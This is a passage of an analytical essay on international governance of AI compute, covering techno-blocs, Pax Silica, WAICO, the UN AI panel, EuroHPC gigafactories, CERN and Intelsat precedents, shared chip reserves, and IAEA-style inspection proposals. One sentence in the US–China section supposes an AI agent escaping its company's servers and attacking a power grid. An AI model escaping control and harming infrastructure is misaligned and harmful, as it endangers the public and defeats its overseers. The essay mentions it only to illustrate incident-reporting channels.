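Stephen Weymouth, a political economist at Georgetown University, sees arrangements of this kind as a danger to international order. In *Digital Disintegration*, an essay in the journal *International Organization*, Weymouth (2025) calls them "techno-blocs", which he defines as selective alliances that bring companies into state-led governance of AI infrastructure. Unlike ordinary alliances, which consist of governments, techno-blocs include the dominant companies, and their members use control of chips, compute and models as leverage.

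Weymouth explains the blocs as a response to private power. A few companies decide who can have advanced AI and on what terms, and he compares them to warlords, who also thrive where institutions are weak. Governments need these companies but cannot fully control them, so they make deals with them. In 2025, for example, the United Arab Emirates got access to leading Nvidia chips after it agreed to adopt American security standards and offered finance and cheap energy. China sells partner countries packages of cloud services, cables and surveillance systems, and Weymouth cites a count of 97 Chinese cloud zones in 37 of these countries. The European Union has few leading AI companies, so it relies on making access to its market conditional on obeying its law.

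Weymouth calls the result "illiberal alignment", because the deals are opaque, transactional and exclusive. A few states and companies control the most advanced AI, and everyone else is subordinate to them. This describes the Gulf agreements well. A country with money and power plants could bargain for chips, but a country with neither had nothing to offer. Deals of this kind can therefore make supply more secure for some countries while making access more unequal overall.

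Pax Silica fits the description less well because its San Francisco text is public, it had 25 signatories within nine months, and its members can belong to a rival grouping. Weymouth himself expected overlapping memberships, and he accepts that blocs generally benefit their members.

His claim that the companies' authority lies outside state control has held up less well. Anthropic obeyed the American suspension order the same evening. A company like Anthropic can be very powerful in its dealings with Kenya or Portugal and still obey the US government. If so, a common body that could discipline companies would mainly help states where none of these companies are based. Those states would also want it to restrain the governments behind the companies, which is harder.

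Weymouth's account of trade law suggests how hard it would be to make a common authority over compute effective. The World Trade Organization (WTO) is already a common body with binding rules, but its members designed them for states and for an economy in which goods and services were easy to tell apart. Export controls, platform bans and demands to keep data at home mostly fall outside the rules or within their national security exceptions. Even when a rule applies, the remedy is a retaliatory tariff, which is poorly suited to a digital restriction. This weakens premise 3 as much as it supports premise 2. If states gave a compute authority the same security exception, they could invoke it in the cases that most worry other members.

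### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China proposed a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025. On 16 July 2026, representatives of 29 countries, including China, signed an agreement in Shanghai to establish it. The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026) describes it as an independent intergovernmental organisation headquartered in Shanghai. The founders also include Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan. The Next Web's *29 countries sign a treaty to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization* also lists Brazil, Serbia and Cuba.

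Eight more states, including Vietnam, Iran and Togo, signed at the end of July (Fudan University, *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives*, 2026). By 9 November there were 38 founding members, and China had become the first to ratify, according to a foreign ministry statement in the Chinese business outlet Yicai (2026). The ministry said preparations to get the organisation running were continuing.

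Unlike Pax Silica, WAICO rests on a treaty, so it can have organs and a legal personality, but the official summaries of the treaty describe a modest role. Interfax (2026) reported that the Russian government listed WAICO's main functions as bringing technical standards closer together, making systems work with each other, and encouraging open-source software. Kazakhstan's summary, published by the news site Zakon.kz (2026), adds that members would narrow the technological gap between countries and develop common approaches to governance, for civilian purposes only. Neither summary mentions a power to own compute, share it out, inspect a data centre or settle a dispute over chips.

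Shortly before the WAICO agreement was signed, Guey and colleagues compared the organization's proposed design with fourteen other AI governance instruments and bodies. They gave each one point for having a public charter, a secretariat, a budget, voting rules and a defined membership. WAICO scored 1 out of 5, tied for lowest with two other declarations, while the EU's AI Act scored 5. WAICO has since gained a treaty and a list of founders, so it would score higher now, but who pays and who decides still matter for any work on compute.

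They also scored what each body emphasises, from 0 to 1 on each principle, and combined the scores as

orientation = (sovereignty + development + openness) − (rights + safety).

WAICO scored +2, the UN's new AI bodies 0 and the AI Act −2. Guey and colleagues conclude that no other established multilateral body combines membership open to any state, no test of the applicant's values, and an agenda centred on development. Four of the five researchers work at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and they relied on founding statements, which are better evidence of what any organisation hopes to do than of how it behaves. Still, the finding explains why WAICO attracts governments that fail the democratic tests set by Western groups or resent having to take them.

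It is less clear what these governments will receive. At the conference after the signing, President Xi Jinping offered developing countries 5,000 places in AI training and seminars, as InfoCom's *Συμφωνία 29 χωρών για νέο οργανισμό διεθνούς συνεργασίας στην AI* (2026) reported. Training helps a ministry that already has machines. China cannot easily supply many of these, because export controls limit its own stock and its companies rent compute abroad. It can more easily supply models with public weights, some of which can run on a few older accelerators.

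Kazakhstan had already joined Pax Silica when it signed the WAICO agreement. Neither group has so far made a member choose between them, which suits Kazakhstan and also suggests that membership in either requires little commitment.

### The UN panel and the Global Dialogue

The United Nations has the widest membership but the least coercive instruments. In resolution 79/325 (2025), the General Assembly set the terms for an Independent International Scientific Panel on AI and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel assesses evidence about AI's capabilities, risks and effects on society. The Dialogue brings governments together with companies, researchers and civil society to discuss how to respond. General Assembly resolutions don't normally bind states, and neither the panel nor the Dialogue has power over data centres.

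The first Dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 and started from a preliminary report by the panel. According to Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026), the panel found more than 40 types of AI governance instrument worldwide, most of them voluntary and company-level. The meeting produced a proposal for a "Dialogue of Dialogues", which would connect existing initiatives without creating a regulator above states.

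Costa Rica suggested that, as a modest first goal for 2027, countries agree on shared terms, comparable risk categories, consistent documentation, compatible incident reports, and ways to test models in several languages. This could save a company in Nairobi from certifying the same product five times. It would not help a cloud company that one government orders to hand over records and another forbids from doing so, because the governments want different things even though they understand each other.

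Chatham House accepts that the UN process can't impose binding limits on the United States or China, and recommends building on smaller compute coalitions, in which countries pool machines and expertise to depend less on those two. Its examples include the EU's action plan for AI infrastructure, Brazil's support for 100 joint research projects with Latin American and African partners, and an African scheme that prices computing services in local currencies. Local pricing is useful because a university whose budget is in shillings can't easily commit to a bill in dollars. All these projects still buy their accelerators on the same market as everyone else.

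### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The two governments with the most compute have also begun to talk directly. Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* that the United States announced a dialogue with China on AI and a channel for AI incidents after a summit in September 2026. Presidents Trump and Xi discussed AI again in Shenzhen in November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions made with AI, but no written statement from the talks included this, according to Voice of America.

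A channel for governments to report AI incidents to each other can stop a mistake from becoming a crisis. If an AI agent that escaped from a Chinese company's servers attacked an American power grid, officials in Beijing could quickly say that they had not ordered the attack, and might help to shut the agent down. The channel works only if the government concerned knows about the incident and wants to report it. Neither government would learn from it what the other was training, or gain any right to find out.

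### What the looser arrangements leave unsolved

| Arrangement | Participants | Legal form | Closest thing to a power over compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pax Silica | 25 signatories by August 2026, 10 of the San Francisco text | Political declarations | Cooperation in enforcing each member's own rules |
| WAICO | 38 founding members | Treaty | Common technical standards |
| UN panel and Dialogue | Open to all UN members | General Assembly resolution | Published assessments and shared terms |
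| US–China dialogue | Two | Announced by the United States | A channel for reporting incidents |

Premise 2 holds up well on insecure supply. An order from the supplier's government overrides a contract, and the coalitions have not limited what that government may order. But they have failed to do so because the United States values its freedom to cut off customers, which makes premise 3 doubtful. A government that won't give up that freedom in a non-binding declaration is unlikely to hand it to an international body.

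One counterargument is that a seller can gain by limiting its own power to cut off service. The Dutch government blocked an American purchase over fears about American law, and the EU plans to keep some public work away from providers exposed to foreign orders. In Lokshin's terms, these buyers are imposing a sovereignty premium on American suppliers. If a binding promise of continued service lowered that premium, the promise could be worth more to Washington than the power to cut off service, though the present government shows no sign of thinking so.

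Unequal access to compute results mainly from a shortage of money and chips. The forums offer training and advice instead, and Gulf-style deals are open only to countries with something to trade. A new organisation would do no better without funds or a claim on scarce chips, so its budget would matter more than its legal powers for this problem.

Conflicting rules are the problem for which a permanent body seems least necessary. Pairs of states can settle their differences by treaty, but the number of pairs grows fast. If each of the UN's 193 members wanted an agreement like Estonia's with every other member, they would have to negotiate

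193 × 192 ÷ 2 = 18,528 treaties.

One multilateral convention could replace them all, as the Vienna Convention did for embassies, and it would need no inspectors or council. The obstacle is that states such as the US prefer to keep their claims.

Coalitions can keep chips from a rival and a hotline can pass on a warning about dangerous use, but neither gives a government reason to believe that others are refraining from such use. In the example of the ten countries, each would accept a ban if it could see that the rest obeyed it, and would be foolish to accept one otherwise. The United States isn't in WAICO, China isn't in Pax Silica, and the UN Dialogue includes both but can't inspect either country's data centres. Proposals for an agency with inspectors are meant to supply evidence of compliance, but they depend on the United States and China being more willing to admit inspectors than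 to keep guessing whether the other is complying.

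## Bodies that own or buy compute jointly

A country with too few accelerators needs its own machines or a right to use someone else's, and an agency with inspectors would do little to provide either. In joint provision, states share the cost of computing capacity and divide its use by agreed rules. A common body can own the machines or buy time on machines that companies own. States can also simply pool their national sites, with each government keeping its own site and accepting some users from abroad.

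Whatever its form, a body that owns or buys compute jointly has to decide how much each member pays, where the machines go, who buys and runs them, and who gets the computing time. The European High Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC) has rules for all three forms. It is an EU body based in Luxembourg, and its members are the EU, the participating states and some private associations.

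### Owning, pooling and buying time

EuroHPC owns its most powerful supercomputers. Under its 2021 founding regulation (published on EUR-Lex), the EU pays up to half the cost of buying and running one, and the host state or a group of states pays the rest. Governments apply to host a machine. To spread the machines around, a state that already hosts a large or mid-range one must wait five years before applying for another. EuroHPC's governing board compares applications on total cost, the computing centre's experience, and its building and network connection, and requires the government to commit in writing to paying its share. EuroHPC then buys the machine, and the host's computing centre runs it.

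The EU's share of a machine's computing time matches its share of the total cost. If it has paid half, it gets half the time and the host gets the other half. Public researchers and small companies can use the EU's share free of charge, usually after expert review, while other businesses can buy up to a fifth of that share at market prices. The EU can also demand direct access in an emergency or for its defence. After at least five years, EuroHPC may transfer the machine to its host at its remaining value, sell it or scrap it.

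JUPITER, in Germany, is among the world's ten most powerful supercomputers, according to EuroHPC JU's *EuroHPC supercomputers confirm Europe's strong position in global rankings* (2026), and EuroHPC expects a second machine of its class in 2027. EuroHPC JU estimates in its *Tender Specifications* (2026) that JUPITER is equivalent to about 24,000 H100s for AI work. Training a frontier model takes roughly four times as many.

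A common body spends much less pooling its members' machines than buying its own. Under the Council of the European Union's *Council Regulation (EU) 2026/150* (2026), a state that has paid for its own machine can ask for a EuroHPC seal if the machine performs at least as well as one of EuroHPC's. EuroHPC then connects the machine to its network but contributes nothing to its cost, and the state decides how much of the machine's time, if any, to offer others.

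CERN, the European particle physics laboratory near Geneva, has pooled computing capacity for years. About 170 computing centres in some 40 countries process data from its largest particle accelerator, and each promises capacity for the year ahead. This works partly because all the centres want the same scientific results. But users of pooled AI machines would often be competitors, and a government short of compute would be tempted to keep its machines for its own companies.

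### The gigafactory tender

The January 2026 regulation also let EuroHPC support AI gigafactories, which are sites that can develop and run very large AI models. A gigafactory has at least three to four times as many advanced processors as the strongest of the EU's 19 "AI factories" (supercomputing centres equipped for AI). Each site would cost €4–5 billion or more, according to the tender.

The regulation allowed the EU either to pay up to 17 per cent of the cost of the computing equipment and own that share, or to promise to buy computing time of the same value. EuroHPC JU's *FAQs AI Gigafactories*, written before the call, said bidders could choose between the two. The tender EuroHPC published on 30 July 2026 offers only the purchase of computing time.

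EuroHPC wants seven sites for AI gigafactories. ABC News reported in *EU lays out $11.4B for 7 AI gigafactories* (2026) that the Commission offered up to €10 billion of EU and national money and hoped to attract another €20 billion from private investors. The EU would provide half of the public money, and participating states must at least match the EU's share.

| | Four medium sites, each | Three large sites, each | All seven |
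|---|---|---|---|
| First phase: minimum size in H100-equivalents | 25,000 | 40,000 | 220,000 |
| First phase: EU money | €100 million | €200 million | €1 billion |
| Second phase: minimum size in H100-equivalents | 75,000 | 100,000 | 600,000 |
| Second phase: further EU money, at most | €400 million | €800 million | €4 billion |

Only the €1 billion for the first phase is a firm commitment. The remaining €4 billion depends on the EU's budget for 2028–2034, which its governments and Parliament have yet to agree.

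Eighteen of the 27 EU member states have signed the agreement to buy jointly. They include Germany, France, Italy, Spain and Poland, according to The Brussels Times' *EU unveils €10b plan to build 'AI Gigafactories', seeks private investment boost*. The Netherlands, home of ASML, has not signed.

A consortium of companies, sometimes with public partners, proposes a site, raises the capital and buys the chips. It has up to 18 months from signing to open the site. Public payments begin only when the site opens and continue for five years, so taxpayers don't pay for one that never opens. But the consortium has to borrow more at the start than it would with a grant.

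The EU and the states together could pay the equivalent of 34 per cent of the equipment's cost. If that bought 34 per cent of the computing time, they would have about 75,000 H100-equivalents across the seven sites in the first phase. The real figure will be lower, because the hourly price must also cover the building, electricity, staff and profit.

The public buyers get some rights that customers don't usually have. Each consortium needs a coordinator under European control, and staff in the EU must run the core systems. These conditions resemble the higher levels of the proposed cloud act. A body of representatives from the Commission and the paying states must approve any change in the site's ultimate ownership, and any access agreement with foreign entities that might threaten EU security. But the buyers can't simply take over the machines in a crisis. If a government needs a large block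 of processors at once, for example to train a model, the consortium only has to make its best efforts to provide it, so the government is in a much weaker position than if it owned a supercomputer.

### The deadlines since July

EuroHPC moved the deadline for AI gigafactory bids from 12 November to 3 December 2026 after receiving no offers, as Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026) reported on 22 October. The lack of offers three weeks before the deadline is weak evidence of low interest, since bidders for large contracts often submit at the last moment. The later extensions are more informative. On 5 November EuroHPC gave bidders for medium sites until 4 February 2027 so that governments could finish their budget procedures, according to EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026). At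 the end of November it gave bidders for large sites until 30 December to prepare their proposals, as El Derecho's *Bruselas amplía la convocatoria para las gigafactorías de IA de la UE* reported.

EuroHPC had not chosen a site by early December. The Commission still plans to award contracts in early 2027. ECO's *Comissária europeia espera ver as primeiras gigafábricas de IA* (2026) reports that Henna Virkkunen, the EU's technology commissioner, called the delay very regrettable and said member states had asked for it so that they could arrange financing and contracts. She hoped projects could start within a year.

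At least one bid may be in trouble. Presse Augsburg's *Bericht*, citing the newspaper Handelsblatt, reported that Vodafone and the cloud company Ionos had left a consortium planned by the German builder Hochtief. All three declined to comment.

### Customers, budgets and chips

The most serious doubt is about customers. According to the Bulgarian site Fakti, industry experts told the news portal Reporter that very few companies want to rent computing power to train their own models. They estimated that training makes up 30 per cent of current demand and running models 70 per cent, and they objected to a requirement to divide capacity equally between the two. The tender's 50/50 split applies only to the time that public bodies buy at medium sites, and it is between tools for developers and ready-made AI services.

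Virkkunen answers that the Commission had expected four or five proposals and received 77, for 60 locations. This is good evidence that companies want to build subsidised data centres, but the proposals came from would-be sellers of compute and provide little information about buyers. Bidders in the tender are asked for letters of intent and advance contracts from customers, which would be better evidence of demand.

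Those customers may be the American cloud companies that the EU wants to depend on less. The tender lets them act as "anchor customers", which rent a large block of capacity early on, and exempts their services from the general sovereignty conditions. Open Future points out in *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU's AI Gigafactories* (2026) that these companies are among the few with enough demand to make such sites profitable. User screening still applies to their share of the capacity, and bidders must explain how they will widen their customer base. The European AI Forum, which represents over 3,000 AI companies, supported the programme in *Ensuring European Sovereignty in the AI Gigafactory Selection Process* (2026) but asked EuroHPC to protect European sovereignty when it selects the winners.

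The public share is also less than 34 per cent of a site's total cost, because the 34 per cent applies only to computing equipment. EuroHPC's FAQ includes chips, memory, networking, cooling and software in that category, but not the building. If a site cost €5 billion, including €3 billion for equipment, the public share would be €1.02 billion, or about 20 per cent of the total, excluding electricity. A large site could receive the full €1 billion from the EU only if it spent €5.9 billion on equipment, so total public spending may fall short of €10 billion even if every government pays.

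Some of the money may support data centres that would exist anyway. České Radiokomunikace, a Czech company that wants to build a gigafactory near Prague, is already building the data centre and will run it even if its bid fails, according to e15's *Česko má šanci na technologickou investici za desítky miliard*. In such a case, the public buyers would still gain a share of the computing time and some say over who owns the site, but their money would not add a data centre.

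Most of the chips will be American. The Commission says consortia can also buy from suppliers in Europe or "likeminded countries" and may reserve part of their purchases for European start-ups, according to CDE Almería's *EU launches AI Gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. It has also signed letters of intent with Nvidia, AMD and Qualcomm. The regulation lets EuroHPC negotiate framework contracts for processors that every consortium can use, which could get European buyers better prices and earlier deliveries. These measures don't bind the US government, however. If a gigafactory rented more than about 760 H100s' worth of computing to Chinese companies, its supplier could need an American licence for the next delivery.

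The programme is also small. The Decoder's *EU pools up to €30 billion for AI gigafactories* compares its €30 billion with the more than $600 billion that large US technology companies planned to spend in 2026 alone, and those plans have since grown. In the third quarter of 2026, Broadcom shipped nine times as much computing power as the first phase requires across all seven sites. If a consortium signs in April 2027 and takes the full 18 months, its site will open 27 months after the call. By then, quarterly chip sales, measured in computing power, would be eight times larger if they kept doubling every nine months. Consortia may build more than the minimum, but the public contribution is capped.

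The size of a gigafactory matters less to a hospital that needs a model than to a company that wants to compete with OpenAI. The first phase could run many public services and would add considerably to Europe's public supercomputing capacity. But even after the second phase, a single frontier training run would occupy an entire large gigafactory.

### CERN and shared research

People who want governments to build AI together often cite CERN. Twelve European states founded it in 1954 because none of them could alone afford accelerators to rival the American ones. It now has about two dozen members, which contribute roughly in proportion to their national incomes. CERN owns and runs the accelerators, and scientific committees decide which experiments to approve. A richer member therefore pays more without getting a fixed share of accelerator time. EuroHPC, by contrast, divides computing time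 according to how much each member pays.

Sharing compute or equipment suits research whose results are public. CERN's convention keeps it out of military work and requires it to publish its results, so Portugal loses nothing when a German team makes a discovery. AI compute is similar when a joint body trains a model and publishes the weights, because all members can then run it. The 2026 regulation lets EuroHPC give free computing time to European projects that build such open models at the frontier. The comparison with CERN fails when members want compute for their own ministries and companies, because each hour one member uses is unavailable to the others.

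CERN can also plan over decades. Its council approved the Large Hadron Collider in 1994, the machine started in 2008, and physicists expect to use it into the 2040s. AI computing equipment typically has a financial life of five years, according to EuroHPC's FAQ. An owner with €3 billion of such equipment would have to spend €600 million a year just to maintain its capacity. If a treaty's members argued for three years about the site, as states founding a laboratory might, machines bought at the beginning could lose more than half their useful life. The members would do better to start by choosing the site and leave ordering the chips until last.

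### Intelsat and a shared commercial network

Intelsat is the closer precedent for a commercial service. The United States and a group of mostly Western countries set it up in 1964 to provide international satellite communications. They owned the satellites jointly, while each country normally owned the ground stations on its territory. Comsat, a private American company that Congress had authorised two years earlier, represented the United States. Comsat initially held 61 per cent of the investment and managed the whole system.

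Other members resented this, and a permanent agreement that took effect in 1973 reduced Comsat's role. The agreement based each member's investment share, which also largely determined its votes, on its use of the satellites. A country whose share of the traffic rose from 2 to 4 per cent had to put in more capital and became entitled to more of the return. Comsat's share fell as other countries made more calls, and by the end of the decade Intelsat's own staff had taken over management.

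A compute body could borrow Intelsat's rule of tying each member's ownership share to its use of the system. This rule makes heavy users pay for expansion and lets ownership shares change after the founding. The drawback is that poor countries would own little because they would use little. Intelsat partly made up for this by charging every user the same rate for the same service, even where there was little traffic.

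Intelsat also sustained shared ownership even though its equipment wore out quickly. Its first satellite, Early Bird, was designed to last only 18 months, and revenue from telephone calls and television paid for better ones. A compute body with paying customers might fund new chips the same way, while one that relied on annual contributions would have to ask its members to fund them every few years.

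Joint ownership of satellites did not end the members' dependence on the main supplier. American companies built most of the early satellites, and the United States had the rockets to launch them. In the 1970s it agreed to launch Symphonie, a French-German satellite, only if its owners did not use it commercially. Europe then developed its own rocket, Ariane. Dependence on AI chips is similar, although replacing Nvidia and TSMC would probably be harder than developing a rocket.

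The United States had a reason to share satellites that doesn't apply to data centres, because each country that joined the network gave American callers more people to reach. An American company gains little from sharing ownership of a data centre with a ministry in Togo, since it could serve the ministry as a customer without doing so. A group that wanted the United States to join would therefore have to offer something else, such as electricity, capital or secure supply chains.

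Intelsat also began with almost no private rivals. By the 1990s, private satellites and fibre-optic cables were competing with it, and its more than 140 member countries had trouble making decisions quickly. They turned it into a private company in 2001 and kept a small intergovernmental organisation to check that the company still served countries that depended on it. A joint compute body would face strong competitors from the start, since five American companies already own most of the world's AI compute.

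### A shared reserve for middle powers

Canada, Japan, South Korea and similar middle powers have money and industry but can't build a whole AI supply chain alone. They could pool compute to train their own frontier model, but the training would be expensive and would soon need repeating. A more modest plan is a shared reserve of compute, large enough to keep their essential services running if a foreign supplier cuts them off. They would continue to buy American or Chinese AI in normal times.

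The reserve could help even if nobody ever used it. Suppose that losing its AI services would do a country 10 units of harm and giving in to a supplier's demand would do it 4, so the country gives in. If a reserve keeps the hospitals and the tax office working and so reduces the harm from losing the services to 3, the country can refuse, and a supplier that knows this has less reason to threaten to cut off the services.

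Sharing also looks cheaper than holding separate reserves. Imagine ten countries that would each need 2,000 H100s in an emergency, and give each a 10 per cent chance of being cut off in any year. Separate reserves would take 20,000 chips. If the cut-offs were independent of each other, the chance that at most three countries would need help in the same year is

0.349 + 0.387 + 0.194 + 0.057 ≈ 0.987.

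A common reserve of 6,000 chips would then be enough in almost 99 years out of 100. At the H100's 2022 price, the chips would cost $204 million instead of $680 million. (All the other numbers in the example are invented.)

The saving depends on the cut-offs being independent, but the suspension of Claude Fable 5 hit every country at once. If that happened again, all ten countries would turn to the reserve together, and each would get 600 chips, 30 per cent of what it needed. The members could buy a bigger reserve, which would use up the saving, or agree in advance which services come first. A shared reserve protects better against a fire, an attack or a dispute with one member than against an American order that applies to every member.

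The chips shouldn't sit idle, because they lose value whether or not anyone uses them. Members could lend them to researchers on condition that the work stops in an emergency. EuroHPC's supercomputers come with a right of direct access, so they are a better legal model for a reserve than the gigafactories, whose operators only promise their best efforts. But EuroHPC relies on EU law and the EU's Court of Justice. Canada, Japan and South Korea have no common court, so they would need a treaty barring a host government from keeping the machines. Placing the machines in several countries would limit the damage if a host kept them anyway.

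The reserve would also need models with published weights, or licences that no foreign government could suspend, and ministries would have to practise switching to the reserve. American export controls could still stop the members from replacing the chips, but the members would have perhaps five years to find another supplier or settle the dispute, whereas customers of Claude Fable 5 had a few hours.

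## Bodies that inspect and limit the use of compute

A shared reserve would give its members more compute, but it would not stop anyone from training a dangerous model. Some governments and researchers therefore want a body that restricts what people may use compute for. Such a body would not need to own any machines.

### Inspection, licensing and prohibition

An inspection body checks which machines a country has and whether the country uses them as declared. A licensing body goes further by requiring operators to get its permission before they start a large training run or open a large data centre. A prohibition bans some uses regardless of what the operator promises.

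The power to inspect and the power to limit can exist separately. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects nuclear sites, but national regulators license the reactors. The Biological Weapons Convention prohibits biological weapons but has no inspectors, so its members rely on each other's assurances and their own intelligence agencies.

Rules of this kind usually apply above a compute threshold. Some thresholds count the operations in a whole training run, and others measure the size of a cluster, a group of connected chips. The two are related:

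operations = chips × operations per second per chip × share of that speed achieved × seconds.

Sixteen H100 chips, each running at half its top speed of 1.979 × 10¹⁵ operations a second, would take about 7.3 days to perform 10²² operations. A site with 100,000 of them would take less than two minutes. Inspectors can therefore use a site's size to estimate what its owner could train, but not to determine what the owner has trained.

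The EU's AI Act requires developers of models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations to assess and reduce the models' risks and report serious incidents, but it doesn't require them to get a licence. Ansari (2026) points out in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* that the EU relies on developers' own figures and has no independent technical means of checking them.

### Why regulators look at compute

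Data and algorithms are harder to regulate than compute because they are easy to copy and hard to count. People worry about what finished models can do, and governments could regulate those abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. By the time a test reveals a dangerous ability, someone may already have stolen or published the weights.

Ansari draws on earlier research to give three reasons why compute is easier to govern. Large training runs need buildings and a great deal of power, so outsiders can detect them. Sellers can refuse to supply chips. Computing operations can be counted, so rules can be based on a measurable quantity.

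Oversight of AI chips is also easier because few companies make them. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that 6 to 59 manufacturers make each of the sensitive goods that nuclear suppliers control, while many steps in making AI chips involve only one to three companies. He thinks a useful chip register could begin with reports from Nvidia, TSMC, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta. Such a register would not affect most electronics, since fewer than one chip in 400,000 is an advanced AI chip.

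### How the International Atomic Energy Agency works

The IAEA, founded in 1957, promotes nuclear energy and checks that countries don't divert nuclear material to weapons. It carries out most of its inspections under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Every member of the treaty except the five recognised nuclear powers promises not to acquire nuclear weapons and agrees to checks on all its nuclear material.

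Each country signs a safeguards agreement with the agency. It declares its nuclear sites, keeps accounts of the material at each one, and reports changes. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they measure on site. Between visits, seals and cameras show whether anyone has moved anything. The agency has more than 23,000 seals and 1,400 cameras in place, according to figures quoted in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025).

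Declarations are of little use if a country leaves a site out. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside its declared sites. In 1997 the International Atomic Energy Agency adopted an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it.

If the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) finds that a country has broken its safeguards agreement, it reports the country to the UN Security Council, which can impose sanctions. The board reported Iran in February 2006, and the first sanctions followed that December. The IAEA can't force a country to comply. North Korea left the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb three years later.

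### Testing the nuclear comparison

The comparison with uranium works best for production. Enriched uranium and advanced chips are both expensive, have civilian and military uses, and come from a few large plants. In response to the common criticism that AI, unlike uranium, is intangible software, Belfield argues that only the finished model is intangible, because training needs costly equipment and electricity. But a thief can copy finished weights without the owner losing them, and no inspector can count the copies. An AI agency would therefore have to act before or during training, when the physical evidence exists.

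AI chips are harder to detect than nuclear material because a smuggled chip looks like any other electronics. Nuclear material is radioactive, so border guards can find it with instruments and inspectors can pick up traces of it in dust.

Uses of compute are also harder to tell apart than uses of uranium. Most power reactors run on uranium enriched to about 5 per cent or less, while weapons normally need around 90 per cent, so inspectors can infer a lot about the material's purpose by measuring its enrichment. But the same accelerator can train a dangerous model and summarise patients' records on the same day.

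The IAEA also works with quantities that hardly change. It treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form as roughly enough for a bomb, and the physics behind that figure is fixed. But the compute needed for a dangerous model may well fall sixfold in a year.

An AI agency would differ from the IAEA most in which countries it had to inspect. The NPT let the five nuclear powers, including the United States and China, keep their weapons, and they accept IAEA inspections at home only voluntarily. An AI agency would have to inspect those two countries above all, because most of the chips and the leading developers are there. Both can veto Security Council resolutions, so reporting either one to the Council would achieve little. Cold War arms control is a closer model for inspecting them. The superpowers watched each other with satellites for years before they agreed to on-site inspections.

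Belfield answers two other objections. The first is that governments agreed about nuclear danger in 1957 but don't agree about AI. He replied in 2024 that the main states already agreed to a remarkable degree that frontier AI could threaten national security, and that testing models would supply further evidence. His view looks optimistic because in January 2025 the US government revoked the executive order that had required American developers to report large training runs. The second objection is that the IAEA has failed. He responds by citing its 178 members and most experts' favourable assessments. But the agency's success took time, as its standard inspection agreement came more than a decade after its founding and the additional protocol came 40 years after its founding.

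### Belfield's four institutions

Belfield's plan begins with domestic rules. Governments would require developers to notify them of training runs above about 10²⁶ operations, protect model weights from theft, report on large data centres and share the results of safety tests. The notification requirement could later become a licensing requirement if regulators gained the power to refuse a run or a release.

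An International AI Agency would make these national rules consistent, monitor whether countries applied them, and help countries benefit from AI. Inspections would come last and cover only the largest clusters. Inspectors might, for example, check randomly chosen racks for signs of tampering with the monitoring equipment.

A Secure Chips Agreement would give countries a reason to cooperate, because members would export large numbers of advanced chips only to states the agency had found compliant. The NPT similarly bars nuclear exports to countries without the required safeguards. The remaining institution, a partnership of the United States, its allies and companies, would train frontier models at secure joint sites.

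Offering chips in exchange for compliance should work well on frontier developers, because they need each new generation to keep up. It has less effect on a state that only wants to run existing models, since the chips it already has will keep working for years. The agreement Belfield describes also allows exports to compliant states without obliging anyone to sell, so a country could pass every inspection and still lose its supply in a dispute with the United States.

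He acknowledges that export limits also encourage smuggling and rival chip industries, and that importers may resent a system that allows only some states to have a dangerous capability. He also thinks an agency of US allies that excludes China is more likely than one that includes it. He argues that the agreement would at least offer China a way to regain access to chips, which the existing export controls don't. But if China stayed outside, the agency couldn't provide the evidence that American officials would most want.

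### The draft agreement against superintelligence

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American research group, published a draft agreement built around the United States and China. They fear that artificial superintelligence, meaning AI substantially smarter than people at every cognitive task, would lead to human extinction. Their agreement would halt progress towards superintelligence until developers can proceed safely, which might take decades.

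| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Advance report, written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site, and listed techniques only |
| Over 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| Further training of an older model, over 10²³ | Prohibited |

The agreement's technical body could make exceptions for uses it considers safe, such as medical technology or self-driving cars. The limits are low by recent standards. DeepSeek-V3, a leading Chinese model, took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train, and by mid-2025 between 50 and 100 models had exceeded 10²⁴. People could keep using those models.

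A site with 100,000 H100s could reach the prohibited level in under three hours, so the draft also covers hardware. Any cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents (16 cost about $500,000 in 2025) would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Countries would update their lists every 90 days and give 14 days' notice before moving chips. The American chip rule of November 2026 starts at about 758 H100s, 47 times the draft's threshold. Under the draft, a health ministry that ran its own copy of a model on 100 H100s would have to admit inspectors, but it could keep using the model to answer doctors' questions.

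Monitoring would begin in the factories that make the memory and processors and follow each chip until someone installs it. Factories that the agreement's staff couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement would normally get no AI chips, so the draft uses the same incentive as Belfield's plan.

Verification in the data centres could combine resident inspectors, cameras, measurements of power and network traffic, and operators' declarations of what the chips are doing. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work and compare the results. If these methods didn't give enough assurance, the chips would stay switched off.

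Scher and colleagues think that a site with more than 100,000 H100-equivalents would be hard to hide, and that intelligence services could probably find sites of around 10,000. They are unsure about sites of 1,000 and expect those below 100 to be difficult to find. Enforcing a limit of 16 H100-equivalents would therefore depend heavily on each government's honesty about what is on its own territory. The draft tries to reduce that dependence with short-notice inspections and whistleblower protections.

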